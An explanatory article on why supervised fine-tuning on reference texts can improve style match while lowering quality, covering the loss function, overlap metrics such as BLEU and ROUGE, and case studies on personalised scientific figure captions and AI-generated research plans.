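# Fine-tuning on reference text: when a model learns the style of its target and loses quality

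## What fine-tuning on reference text optimises and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on examples that pair an input with a reference text the model should produce for that input. The input might be a figure from a scientific paper and the reference its published caption, or the input might be a news article and the reference a journalist's summary. Developers use SFT to turn a general-purpose model into one that answers questions, translates, or writes like a particular author or publication. It is simple and often works well, but it can improve a model's style match, meaning its resemblance to the references in wording, tone and structure, while making its outputs less accurate or less useful than before. The model's quality has then fallen, where quality means how well an output serves its purpose, judged independently of its likeness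 to the reference. Style match can improve while quality falls largely because of the formula that the training minimises.

### The loss, token by token

A language model handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that can be whole words or pieces of words. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". At each point in a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3) a probability of coming next. Generating text means picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating the process.

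Call the input x and the tokens of the reference y₁ to yₙ. The model's probability for the whole reference is the product of its probabilities for each token, given x and the reference tokens before it. Training works with the logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum, and flips the sign to get something to minimise:

L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

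The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss adds up the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each reference token. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.11, one given 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.61. Training adjusts the model's weights with each batch to lower the total.

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the reference tokens. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) writes the target at each step as a distribution with all its weight on the reference token. If the reference reads "accuracy rises" and the model gives "rises" a probability of 0.5, the loss at that step is 0.69, whether the other 0.5 is on "increases", which would have been just as good, or on "falls", which would have been false. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who trained summarisers at OpenAI, complained in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*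 that the objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms.

The sum also weights every token equally, so the loss for getting a "not" wrong depends only on the probability the model gave the correct token, even if the error reverses the meaning of the sentence. In their position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) emphasise this equal weighting and argue that common, easy tokens take up most of the training and crowd out the rare ones that determine correctness. The crowding-out claim seems somewhat doubtful as stated, since a token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the update.

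### Matching the references, good and bad

So much for a single reference. Over a large dataset, think of the references for a given input as draws from a distribution q, the range of things that authors write in that situation and how often they write each. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows how the average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

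H(q) is the entropy of the references, which measures how much they vary, and training doesn't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all possible outputs y of q(y) × log [q(y)/p(y)]. It is zero when the model's distribution p equals the reference distribution q and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing p closer to q.

The formula has no term for truth or for usefulness to a reader. They affect training only to the extent that the references have them, and even a truthful author may have relied on knowledge that the model lacks. Shen and colleagues say that a developer wants outputs that score highly on some human utility that nobody observes directly, and that SFT implicitly treats the dataset as a faithful proxy for it.

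Suppose that 60% of the reference captions for some kind of figure are vague ("Results on the test set") and 40% are informative, and treat these as just two options. A model that matches the references perfectly has reached the lowest possible loss. Its captions are informative 40% of the time if we sample them at random from its distribution, but never if it always outputs the most likely option.

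The loss can penalise a model for doing better than its references. In this dataset, 60% of the reference captions are vague and 40% are informative. A model that gives the informative caption 99% of the time has a divergence from the references of 0.6 × log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.99), or about 2.09. A model that is vague 99% of the time gets about 1.18. The loss therefore favours the nearly useless captioner over the nearly ideal one, because vague captions are more common and the penalty for leaving out a common kind is larger. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) generalises this result. If the references put a share a of their weight on some set of outputs and the model puts only b there, the divergence is at least a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)), which grows without limit as b goes to zero. Stiennon and colleagues had already explained that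 the objective rewards putting probability on every human demonstration, including low-quality ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) repeats the point as a reason to train on human judgements of quality instead.

Always taking the likeliest output is an ordinary choice. Stiennon and colleagues generated all the summaries for their final human evaluations at temperature zero, which picks the likeliest token at every step, because it gave better results than more random sampling. Their result is consistent with the caption example. Always taking the likeliest output reproduces whichever kind of caption is in the majority, so if 60% of the captions had been informative, the model would have produced informative captions every time.

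Real text offers more than two options, which mostly favours vague captions, because they tend to be alike while informative ones can take many forms. If 40% of the references share one vague wording and the other 60% are spread evenly over thirty informative wordings, each informative wording has a probability of only 2%. The vague wording is then the most likely caption, even though most of the references are informative.

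### A good likelihood does not guarantee good samples

No model matches its references exactly, and the loss constrains how it differs from them. Zeng and colleagues describe SFT as "mode covering", meaning that the trained distribution spreads to cover everything in the references. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) illustrates the drawback by fitting one bell curve to data in separate clusters. Minimising the same divergence as SFT produces a wide curve that gives no data point a tiny probability but puts a great deal of probability between the clusters, where there are no data. For text, that region would be outputs that no author would have written.

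A model with a very good loss can still produce bad outputs. Theis and colleagues, writing about images, give an argument for this from van den Oord and Dambre. The argument uses a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from pure noise. Any real image is at least one hundredth as probable under the mixture as under the excellent model alone, so the loss on it rises by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The scores of competing models on 32 by 32 pixel colour images can differ by thousands of nats, so a rise of 4.61 would be negligible even though 99% of the samples are noise.

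The same calculation applies to text, provided the text is long. Suppose the average loss is 2 nats per token. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the exponential of that average, or 7.4. Over a 300-token abstract, the mixture adds at most 4.61 nats to a total of 600, which raises perplexity to no more than 7.5. Over a five-token caption, the same 4.61 nats would raise perplexity to 18.6, an obvious increase. The argument is therefore much stronger for research plans and stories than for captions.

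A model can also produce excellent samples but have a very poor likelihood on new data. One example is a lookup table of memorised training images with imperceptible noise added to each.

This example proves that a model can have a good likelihood and still produce dreadful samples, but it doesn't show how often training leads to such a model. Theis and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with better likelihoods did fool human observers more often, though it used small image patches and only models trained on this one kind of objective. They also point out that their mixture would still do well at classifying or repairing real images, because any real image is so much likelier under the good component that the noise has almost no effect on the calculation. Likelihood is a useful measure, but it cannot replace reading what the model writes.

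### Errors when the model continues its own text

A second gap between the loss and the outputs comes from the text that precedes each prediction. In the formula, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the reference, even if it favoured a wrong token at an earlier step. This is called teacher forcing. During generation, the model predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, including any mistakes. This mismatch is known as exposure bias.

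Suppose each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error from which the text never recovers. After 100 tokens, 37% of outputs are still sound, and after 300 tokens, 5% are. Assuming no recovery is harsh, but Shen and colleagues think SFT pushes models in that direction because references present every preceding step as correct, so the model gets no practice at noticing and correcting errors.

Researchers have measured the effect in distillation, where a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) sums the student's per-token divergence from the teacher, separately on reference text and on the student's own text, and finds that the gap between the two totals widens as outputs get longer. *DistillLens* (2026) expresses the excess error as a percentage of the error the student would have made if the preceding text had always been perfect.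 Both measurements need a teacher that can supply next-token probabilities after any opening text, including text that contains mistakes. Human authors cannot supply these probabilities, so when the references are written by humans, somebody has to judge the finished text.

The theory of "cascading errors" is less settled than the name suggests. Shen and colleagues cite results in which the bound on the error grows faster than the length of the output, but Zeng and colleagues report recent work showing that exactly minimising the SFT loss gives guarantees that do not weaken over long sequences. They add that neural networks cannot be trained to that exact minimum, and that they know of no study of the effects of the remaining error. These guarantees also only mean that the model will perform not far below whoever wrote the references, so they do not rule out a loss of quality if the starting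 model was already better than those writers.

### Scores that count shared words

Developers have traditionally scored a model trained to match references by comparing its outputs with references. The two best-known overlap metrics are BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation. Both count n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Its standard form combines the shares for sequences of one to four words and penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. Lin's *ROUGE* defines ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. Researchers often report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

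For example, a figure might plot a model's accuracy on test data as the noise in the data increases, with the published caption "Results on the test set". One system generates "Results on the dev set", which is wrong because the dev set is a separate portion of the data used during development. But four of the five words match, so precision and recall are both 4/5, and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.8. A second system generates "Accuracy falls as noise rises", which correctly describes what the figure shows but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Counting matching word pairs instead of single words lowers the wrong caption's score to 0.5, but the correct caption still scores 0.

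Lin recognised this problem, noting that when the reference is "police killed the gunman", "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score. His variant ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, scores them 0.75 and 0.5 respectively. But it still gives the wrong caption 0.8. Such metrics were developed to save work, since even a simple manual evaluation at one annual summarisation contest would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin did check his scores against human judgements of how much content each summary covered.

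Relying on that correlation can mislead. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research*, argued with two counterexamples that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. This whole family of metrics assumes that good text closely matches the reference, as Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, stress that the scores can be no better than the references. Overlap metrics are a further problem for a model fresh from SFT, because they largely retest what the model was just trained to do.

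### Measures that leave the reference out

Human ratings are the oldest alternative, and Lan and colleagues still call them the gold standard, though they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the original post, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Even careful raters disagree. The project's researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

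An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. It is cheap to run and adapts to almost any task, but it has its own biases.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or machine uses to grade an output. For a caption, the criteria might include naming the plotted quantities and describing how they are related.

Fact checks test an output's statements against a source. Ito and colleagues describe two common kinds. One answers the same questions from the source and from the output, then compares the answers. The other uses a model to predict whether the source implies or contradicts the output's claims. Neither measures other aspects of quality, such as whether the text is verbose or incoherent.

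Likeness to a good reference usually goes along with quality, but it becomes a less reliable sign of quality once a model is trained to increase it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among systems that haven't been trained on the references, likeness is informative because a system that cannot summarise will not produce text that resembles a good summary. SFT makes likeness the target. The model can then raise its score by learning stock phrases, typical length and the customary opening, which are easy to learn because they recur across thousands of references, whether or not the content improves. Stiennon and colleagues called both the prediction of reference summaries and ROUGE "rough proxies" for summary quality. Overoptimisation occurs when a model keeps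 improving on such a proxy while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

To detect this loss of quality, an experiment has to score the starting model, the fine-tuned model and the references on the same inputs, using a measure that does not reward similarity to the references. Without the starting model's score, a poor result for the fine-tuned model may only mean that the task is hard. The references' scores help show whether the model failed to match them or matched references that were poor to begin with. If the model starts above the references and drops to their level after fine-tuning, it has imitated them faithfully, and better references would be the remedy. If it ends up below both the references and the starting model, it has learned the references' style but lost quality in the process, and better references alone may not restore that quality.

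Stiennon and colleagues came close to this design in 2020. They had people judge the human reference summaries alongside the models' summaries, and they included the starting model as a baseline, with sample summaries in its prompt. Their supervised model, with 6.7 billion parameters, received the top overall score for 20% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references, so training on the references had brought the model roughly to their level.

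A judge who sees the reference as an answer key will reward similarity to it regardless of the instructions, so the references have to be mixed in unlabelled with the other candidates. The effect of length also needs checking, because length accounted for about a third of the gap that Stiennon and colleagues found between this supervised model and a same-sized model they trained on human preferences.

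## Scientific figure captions that match the author but inform less

Figure captions in scientific papers range from three words to a long paragraph. Researchers have run an annual contest for caption-writing systems since 2023, and in 2025 they asked entrants to match the style of the paper each caption came from. One team fine-tuned a model on authors' captions and reported a "fundamental trade-off" between matching an author's style and maintaining caption quality. This conflict does appear in the team's results, but mostly for figures whose authors wrote poor captions.

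### Two datasets of captions

The captions come from SciCap, a dataset that researchers at Pennsylvania State University built from papers on arXiv, a public repository of research papers. According to *Five Years of SciCap* (Huang, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), the first version, released in 2021, held 133,543 single-panel graphs from computer science papers. By then Adobe Research was working on the same problem, and the two groups began working together. For the first SciCap Challenge, in 2023, they expanded the collection to 476,389 figures from eight fields. Each figure comes with its image, the text inside the image (such as axis labels and legends) and the paragraphs of the paper that mention it.

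In *Summaries as Captions*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) traced about 75% of the words in captions to the paragraphs that mention the figure. Some of that overlap is shared vocabulary, since a random paragraph from the same paper accounted for 44%. They then fine-tuned Pegasus, a summarisation model, to write captions from the paragraphs mentioning each figure, without the image, and it did better than models that worked from the image.

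Ng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *LaMP-Cap*, turned the collection into a test of personalised captioning. From each of 110,828 papers, they picked one figure at random as the target. They gave the model a "profile" of up to three other figures from the same paper, with their captions and paragraphs, as examples of how the authors write. About half the targets have only one profile figure. Most papers have several authors, and outsiders can't tell who wrote which caption, so the profile captures the habits of a paper rather than those of a single author.

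Ng and colleagues tested four general-purpose models without fine-tuning, and all four wrote captions that overlapped more with the author's when given the profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's BLEU-4 score rose from 0.160 without a profile to 0.234 with all the available profile figures. But about 95% of that gain, weighting by the number of figures, came from the fifth of the figures whose captions closely resembled another caption in the same paper. Gemini's score on these 2,513 figures, which Ng and colleagues separated out, rose from 0.164 to 0.505, compared with a rise from 0.159 to 0.164 on the other 9,690. The same fifth accounts for about two thirds of Llama 4 Scout's improvement.

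This is likely because papers often contain runs of near-identical captions, such as "Accuracy on dataset A" followed by "Accuracy on dataset B", and a model given one of them can copy the pattern. A high overlap score on this dataset is therefore rather weak evidence that a model has learned an author's style. Ng and colleagues also caution that a caption similar to the author's isn't necessarily useful to readers.

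### About half the authors' captions are little help

In 2023, Huang and colleagues studied how useful the authors' captions are. They took 438 captions of line charts from computational linguistics papers, discarded those with extraction errors, and rated the remaining 399. The raters saw each caption next to its figure and the full paper, and rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of captions for which they agreed or strongly agreed with each statement, and each rating's correlation with helpfulness.

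| Statement about the caption | Raters agreed | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| It includes names, important words or numbers from the figure | 84.71% | 0.206 |
| It describes visual features such as colour, shape or trend | 16.04% | 0.523 |
| It states the main message or conclusion | 18.55% | 0.686 |
| It helped the rater understand the figure's message | 46.12% | |

Fewer than one in five captions state a conclusion, the feature most strongly associated with helpfulness. Most name what is plotted, which has the weakest association. Huang and colleagues call 53.88% of captions unhelpful.

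That number counts neutral ratings as unhelpful, the raters were coauthors of the study, and the sample covers one kind of chart in one branch of computer science, yet later papers cite it as a fact about arXiv in general. A broader sample does give it some support. *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?* (Hsu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of the 2023 contest looked for good captions to use as references. Starting from 1,000 random figures across all eight fields, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade the captions from 1 to 6 and kept the 769 that scored 5 or 6. They then checked these by hand and kept 460, which is 46% of the original sample, the same share that the earlier raters had found helpful. GPT-4 alone would have passed 77%, so its grading seems to be much more lenient than people's.

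A model trained on all these captions learns from the bad ones too. Huang and colleagues showed this by training two versions of Pegasus on the same kind of input, one with every caption and the other with only captions of at least 30 tokens, because earlier research had found that longer captions help readers more. The version trained on long captions produced text that overlapped much less with the author-written captions, with a ROUGE-2 score of 0.154 against 0.212. Three PhD students in language processing, none of them coauthors, then ranked the two versions' captions and the author's caption for 90 figures, with 1 as the best and 3 as the worst. The version trained on long captions had an average rank of 1.930, about the same as the author-written captions at 1.919 and significantly better than the version trained on everything, at 2.152.

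Splitting the test captions by helpfulness explains the reversal. Most models' captions, including those from the Pegasus trained on all captions, overlapped more with the unhelpful test captions than with the helpful ones. Captions from the Pegasus trained on long captions overlapped more with the helpful ones. The Pegasus trained on all captions wrote an average of 14 tokens per caption, about half the authors' average of 26.8, which fits the tendency of likelihood-trained models to favour short stock phrases.

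The judges may have preferred one version because its captions were longer. The preferred version's captions averaged 38 tokens, nearly three times as many as its rival's. The judges also agreed with one another only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was between 0.13 and 0.27.

### Fine-tuning a model to write like the paper

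Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), who reported the trade-off, knew about the bad captions and tried to remove them. In *Personalized Scientific Figure Caption Generation*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters that takes images and text. For the target figure, the model receives the image, the text inside it, the paragraphs that explain the figure and the sentences that mention it. For each profile figure, it receives the same inputs plus the caption. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that mimicking the author's writing style is the most important thing.

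To clean the training data, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 captions from 1 to 6 on how well each would help readers understand the important information. They trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to reproduce those grades. On 200 held-out captions, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.759 with GPT-4.1's. They ran this scorer over the training set, removed every caption that scored 2 or lower, and trained the larger model for one pass through the remaining data.

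On the 12,270 test figures, the fine-tuned Qwen scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the profiles but no fine-tuning. Qwen's BLEU-4 was 0.304 against Gemini's 0.278, and its ROUGE-L was 0.555 against 0.540.

These leads are small. Ng and colleagues had reported a BLEU-4 of 0.234 for a preview version of the same Gemini model with full profiles, so differences in version, inputs and scoring between the two papers changed the score by more than fine-tuning did. Qwen's lead in ROUGE-L also shrinks as the profile grows, from 0.024 with one profile figure to 0.004 with three. A few examples in the prompt seem to supply much of what the fine-tuning taught, though the papers with three profile figures may differ in other ways.

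Most of the overlap that BLEU and ROUGE measure comes from having the right content to write about, so Kim and colleagues are too quick to read the gains in these scores as better imitation of the author's style. When they gave the model only the figures and the profile captions, which carry most of the style, BLEU-4 was 0.123. Adding the paragraphs raised it to 0.295, and adding the remaining inputs raised it to 0.304. Both metrics count shared words, so they cannot distinguish a borrowed phrase from a correctly named variable.

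Kim and colleagues then ran their scorer on the outputs. Both models averaged around 3 out of 6, with the fine-tuned Qwen slightly below Gemini and the author-written captions above both. The result surprised them because they had kept the worst captions out of the training data. They concluded that fine-tuning optimises mainly for matching the reference tokens, and that quality suffers as a result.

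### Is the trade-off fundamental?

That conclusion describes the SFT loss fairly, but the experiment is weak evidence that the loss did any damage here. Showing damage would require comparing Qwen before and after fine-tuning, and the paper reports only the fine-tuned model. It compares that model with Gemini, which is a different model and probably a stronger one. The published numbers don't show whether the untuned Qwen would have scored 2.5, in which case fine-tuning improved both style match and quality, or 3.5, in which case it reduced quality.

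The scores for the authors' own captions also complicate the claim. Their average quality is higher than either model's, so a model that reproduced every author's caption word for word would get a perfect ROUGE-L and better average quality than both models. Quality could still drop as a model moved closer to the references, if it learned the authors' phrasing sooner than it learned to find the right content. That is the pattern to worry about with SFT, but it would be a fault in how this model imitates, which a better imitator would not have.

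The scorer's correlation of 0.759 is with GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how well the scores agree with readers. Grading captions this way goes back to *GPT-4 as an Effective Zero-Shot Evaluator for Scientific Figure Captions*, a 2023 study built on human judgements of 3,600 captions for 600 figures. Its correlation between GPT-4's grades and those of PhD students was about 0.5, so one set of grades accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Kim and colleagues collected no human ratings and give no margin of error, so a "slightly lower" average on a small model's copy of GPT-4.1's grades is weak evidence of lower quality. The lower score is more credible, though, because if the scorer had a bias, it would probably have favoured the fine-tuned model. The scorer is itself a Qwen model, and the captions that Qwen trained on had all passed its filter.

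Kim and colleagues also suggest that style and quality may occupy "partially orthogonal subspaces" inside the model, but they did not examine the model's internals to check. If this were true, it would count against a fundamental trade-off, because a model can change along one direction without changing along another that is orthogonal to it. Training for style would then not target quality, but it would not have to reduce it either.

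The filter was probably mild, which would help explain why it improved results less than the team expected. Much of the same team had built MLBCAP for the 2024 contest, described in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For that project, GPT-4o graded 3,000 training captions on the same scale, giving only 15% a 2 or lower and 76% a 5 or 6. If GPT-4.1 graded similarly, removing captions that scored 1 or 2 would leave most of the data unchanged, including many captions that human raters would call unhelpful.

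MLBCAP's own filter was much stricter. It kept only captions that scored 5 or 6, had more than one sentence and ended in a full stop. On a sample of 200 test figures, adding the filter raised the average caption score from 4.612 to 4.905 for Llama 3 8B, and from 4.575 to 4.910 for another small model, Yi-1.5 9B. So filtering references seems to help, by about 0.3 on a six-point scale. GPT-4o still did better, at 5.305, with no fine-tuning and no filtered data, though any bias in the grading method would favour a large OpenAI model. The gain from filtering may also be overstated, because the same score was used to select the training captions and to measure the improvement.

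### Writing to a quality score

Filtering throws weak captions away. Kim and colleagues' proposed remedy keeps the information about which captions are weak and lets the model use it. During training, the model first predicts the quality score s of the author's caption from the inputs x, and then writes the caption y with that score in front of it. The loss becomes

L = −log p(s | x) − log p(y | x, s)

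where the second term is the usual sum over the tokens of the caption. The first term trains the model to guess how good a caption this paper's authors would have written, and the second trains it to write a caption of that grade.

In the earlier example, 60% of the captions for the figures are vague and 40% are informative, so a model trained with ordinary SFT is always vague if it always gives its most likely output. If each training caption is labelled with a score, the model can learn to write vague captions after a low score and informative ones after a high score, such as 6. At inference, the prompt then includes the high score. If the labels are right, the captions labelled 6 are not vague, so the loss no longer rewards the model for being vague after a 6.

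Kim and colleagues compared two ways of using the trained model. Either the model writes a caption to match the score it has predicted, or they first replace that prediction with a 6. They grouped the test figures by the score GPT-4.1 had given the author's caption.

| Author's caption scored | Quality, own prediction | Quality, forced 6 | ROUGE-L, own prediction | ROUGE-L, forced 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
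| 1 | 3.410 | 3.743 | 0.498 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 3.236 | 3.423 | 0.571 | 0.535 |
| 3 | 3.522 | 3.582 | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 3.962 | 4.000 | 0.548 | 0.553 |
| 5 | 4.406 | 4.435 | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| 6 | 4.917 | 4.956 | 0.502 | 0.509 |

Forcing the top score raised quality by 0.333 and lowered ROUGE-L by 0.029 when the author's caption scored 1. When the author's caption scored 2, quality rose by 0.187 and ROUGE-L fell by 0.036. When it scored 3, hardly anything changed. When it scored 4 or higher, both measures rose, quality by 0.03 or 0.04 and ROUGE-L by 0.005 to 0.008.

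This table is the best evidence against a fundamental trade-off between style match and quality. The two conflict when the author's caption is bad, because a caption more informative than "Results on the test set" has to use words that the author left out. When the author's caption is good, making the model's caption more informative also makes it more similar to the author's, and the model improves slightly on both.

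Kim and colleagues suggest that the fall in ROUGE-L may be an artefact of metrics that count shared words. That is partly right, but some authors habitually leave information out of their captions, and a model that matched their style exactly would do the same. For those papers, a better metric will not remove the conflict between matching the author and informing the reader, so someone has to choose which to prioritise.

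How many papers this affects depends on who grades the captions. In the 2024 project, GPT-4o gave about 19% of captions a score of 3 or lower, but by the human raters' standard in 2023, the share was more than half.

The gains in the lower half of the table are tiny, and without error margins they might be noise. Large gains were unlikely there, because forcing a score of 6 changes little when the model has already predicted a 5 or a 6. A safer conclusion is that forcing the top score does no harm where the author's caption is good.

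Forcing a 6 also produces captions that score well below 6, at 3.743 in the top row. The profile captions come from the same paper and are probably often just as poor, so the prompt combines an instruction to imitate them with a score that calls for better captions. Even without forcing, the model averages 3.410 on figures whose author-written captions scored 1, far above the captions it is supposed to imitate, and falls about a point short on figures whose author-written captions scored 6. Part of this is a statistical effect. Grades are noisy, so some captions scored 1 by bad luck and some scored 6 by good luck, and a second measurement would land closer to the middle.

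Every number in the quality columns is above 3.2, whereas the ordinary fine-tuned model averaged around 3. Learning to predict the scores may have helped even when the model wrote captions to match its own predicted score, but Kim and colleagues don't compare the two models on the same captions.

### What editors preferred

People who judged captions from the contests mostly did not prefer the ones that scored highest on overlap. Hsu and colleagues (journal version 2026) hired three professional editors of academic papers to rank captions from the 2023 contest. For each of 100 figures, the editors ranked six captions by how well they would help a reader understand the figure's message. One caption was the author's, and the others came from the two winning entries, a fine-tuned Pegasus, a fine-tuned chart-reading model called UniChart, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images and was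 not trained on the captions.

All three editors preferred GPT-4V's captions. The authors' captions came second, Pegasus's third, and UniChart's last. GPT-4V's BLEU-4 scores had been among the lowest, between 0.017 and 0.025 depending on the field, while Pegasus had scored between 0.102 and 0.152.

The contest's top entry is a clearer case of overoptimisation than anything in Kim and colleagues' paper. The organisers ranked entries by a version of ROUGE-2 that divides the score by what random text of the same length would get. A team called NJUST-KMG generated candidate captions and trained a second model on them to raise that number. Their entry scored 4.489 against 3.462 for the organisers' plain fine-tuned Pegasus, but the editors ranked the plain Pegasus higher. The winning captions were also shorter, at 8.3 tokens against 12.4 in computer science, and dividing by the random-text score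 favours short captions. The two systems had somewhat different inputs, so the training objective may not be the whole reason for the editors' verdict.

Hsu and colleagues tested for the effect of length, since readers tend to like longer captions. With no limit, GPT-4V's captions were shorter than the authors', at about 34 words to 42, and the editors still preferred them. They preferred them again on another 100 figures when both averaged about 25 words. The third round was meant to be the strictest test but controlled length least well. The prompt told GPT-4V never to exceed the length of the author's caption, yet its captions averaged 44.59 words to the authors' 39.68. The result also held for papers posted between January and March 2024, after the model's stated training cut-off, so GPT-4V had probably not just memorised the papers.

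The editors left 1,123 comments. In about a quarter of them, they explained a ranking by the presence or absence of detail, and in 16%, by whether the caption gave the figure's main message. The 2023 raters had found similar things missing from authors' captions. In the weaker systems' captions, the editors found wrong colours and numbers, text that broke off in the middle ("Delivery ratio vs."), and generic labels such as "IoT Hub Workflow".

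The organisers also scored the systems against only the 460 good captions they had selected by hand, and the ranking barely changed. Bad reference captions therefore can't fully explain GPT-4V's low overlap scores. Even an excellent caption by the author is only one of many good ways to describe a figure.

None of this shows that GPT-4V's captions were accurate. The editors judged how well a caption conveyed the figure's message, which depends only partly on accuracy, and Huang and colleagues concede in their retrospective that many captioning projects, including their own, did not fully check captions against the figures. *SciCap+* (2023), which extended the dataset, reports a more pessimistic result from before GPT-4V. Its model beat human writers on overlap metrics, but people judged the model's captions to be far from good enough.

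### Personalised captions in front of human judges

The 2024 and 2025 contests show how much human judgments can depend on the set-up. In 2024 the organisers switched to human judges and split the contest into tracks for long and short captions. MLBCAP, which fine-tunes several models and has GPT-4o pick and edit the best caption, easily beat the authors' captions in the long track, with an average rank of 1.27 to 2.84. The authors' captions won the short track, with 1.52 to MLBCAP's 1.74. But the organisers had chosen figures for the long track where the author's caption was shorter than the generated ones, and figures for the short track where it was longer, so the judges preferred the longer captions in both tracks.

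The 2025 contest, which bears directly on style, used LaMP-Cap and ranked entries separately by overlap and by human judgement. Huang and colleagues report that entrants successfully mimicked the authors according to the automatic measures, but that this often made the captions worse according to the judges, who consistently preferred unpersonalised captions from GPT-4o.

This is better evidence than Kim and colleagues' scorer provides, because people did the judging, but the retrospective gives no numbers. The comparison also has the same flaw, since GPT-4o and the entries were different systems and the judges may have preferred the stronger model rather than the plainer style. Length may also have influenced them, because systems that imitate authors' captions also copy their brevity.

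In another entry, *Leveraging Author-Specific Context for Scientific Figure Caption Generation*, Timklaypachara, Chiewhawan and colleagues (2025) matched style without fine-tuning the caption writer. They generated a caption from the paper's text, then prompted a model to rewrite it in the style of the profile captions, within 15% of a given length and without adding facts. Rewriting raised BLEU-4 from 0.128 to 0.183. The share of the output's words that also occur in the author's caption rose from 0.40 to 0.51, while the share of the author's words that the output contains fell from 0.55 to 0.53. The rewriting seems mostly to have cut material that the author had not included. Timklaypachara and colleagues call that material irrelevant and describe the results as scientifically accurate, but they measured only overlap, and some of what they cut could have been what the judges liked in GPT-4o's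 plain captions.

Huang and colleagues also mention a test that varied only the amount of personalisation. Judges preferred captions written with one profile figure to those written with none or with all the available figures. In the LaMP-Cap experiments, however, overlap kept rising as figures were added. GPT-4o's BLEU-4 was 0.063 with no profile, 0.103 with one figure and 0.115 with all of them. If the judges saw captions of the same kind, then adding one figure improved both style match and quality, while adding the rest improved style match but not quality. No fine-tuning was involved, so whatever goes wrong beyond one figure isn't specific to SFT.

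Authors often complain that generated captions are too generic and don't fit their style or their field's conventions, which is a practical reason to personalise them. Ng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing*, watched 18 researchers rewrite captions for figures from their own recent papers. The researchers had three unpersonalised drafts from GPT-4o but could not see their original captions. Most copied a large part of a draft and then refined it. They preferred longer drafts that included details from both the text and the image, and found the drafts more useful for graphs of data than for conceptual diagrams.

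That way of working suits a plain, informative draft. An author who knows the figure can restyle a sentence in seconds and delete a detail faster than write one. The study can't show that a personalised draft would have been worse, because the researchers never received one.

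## Research plans that got worse after training on reference plans

None of the caption studies reported the same model's quality before and after SFT on authors' captions. Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta made that comparison for research plans, which are harder to write, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). The model receives a goal and constraints and must propose a study in at most 750 words, covering the method, experiments and controls. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on reference plans extracted from published papers. The model picked up the references' style, but the share of grading criteria that its plans satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%.

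### Turning papers into goals, rubrics and reference plans

Language models produced all the training data. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, read each paper and described up to three new ideas in it. For each idea, it wrote a research goal, a rubric of 15 criteria and a reference plan. The goal described the problem the researchers faced without revealing their solution. Claude-4-Sonnet, an Anthropic model, then cut each rubric to ten criteria and kept the highest-scoring candidate from each paper, using scores it assigned itself. For machine learning, this produced 6,872 training goals from papers accepted at two leading conferences.

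The reference plans are summaries written by Llama-4-Maverick, not by the papers' authors. Maverick's prompt included the full paper, the rubric, and an instruction to omit nothing, but Goel and colleagues found that the summaries were vague and left out many important details.

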